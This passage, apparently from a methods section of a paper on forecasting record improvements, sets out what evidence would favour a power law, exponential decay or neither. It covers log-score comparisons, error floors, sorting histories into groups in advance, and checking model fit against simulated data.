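The power law would gain strong support if it predicted later records better than every other candidate, by a total log score of at least 3, in independent histories of at least a dozen improvements. Its advantage should grow as the forecasts reach further ahead, and short and long histories should give the same exponent. To support the further claim that progress has no limit, the exponent would have to be clearly above −1 in long histories, since the speedruns showed that an estimate from early records is not enough.

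If improvements shrink exponentially, the ratio of each improvement to the one before should stay the same throughout a history. A floor estimated from early records should also match the error rate that reviewers find by inspecting the questions, and later records should stop near it. A floor alone would not be enough to show exponential decay, because a steep power law has one too.

To test the view that conditions determine whether improvements shrink as a power law or exponentially, an analyst would need to sort histories in advance by something other than the improvements themselves, such as the growth of effort or the share of borrowed ideas. If the view is right, one formula should fit better in one group and a different formula in another. A change of form found only by searching for the best breakpoint would be weak evidence, because such searches easily find breaks that aren't there.

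Several results would favour neither formula. Assuming constant improvements might give the best predictions, or the estimate of *m* might fall between the power law and the exponential. Which formula does better might depend on whether the analyst uses log-odds or the probit, two scales that fit the available evidence about equally well. One formula might also fit much better than the other even though neither could plausibly have produced the data. Navarro and colleagues therefore check whether the real results resemble the simulated ones at all, and they do not accept a formula that fails this test just because the other fits worse.
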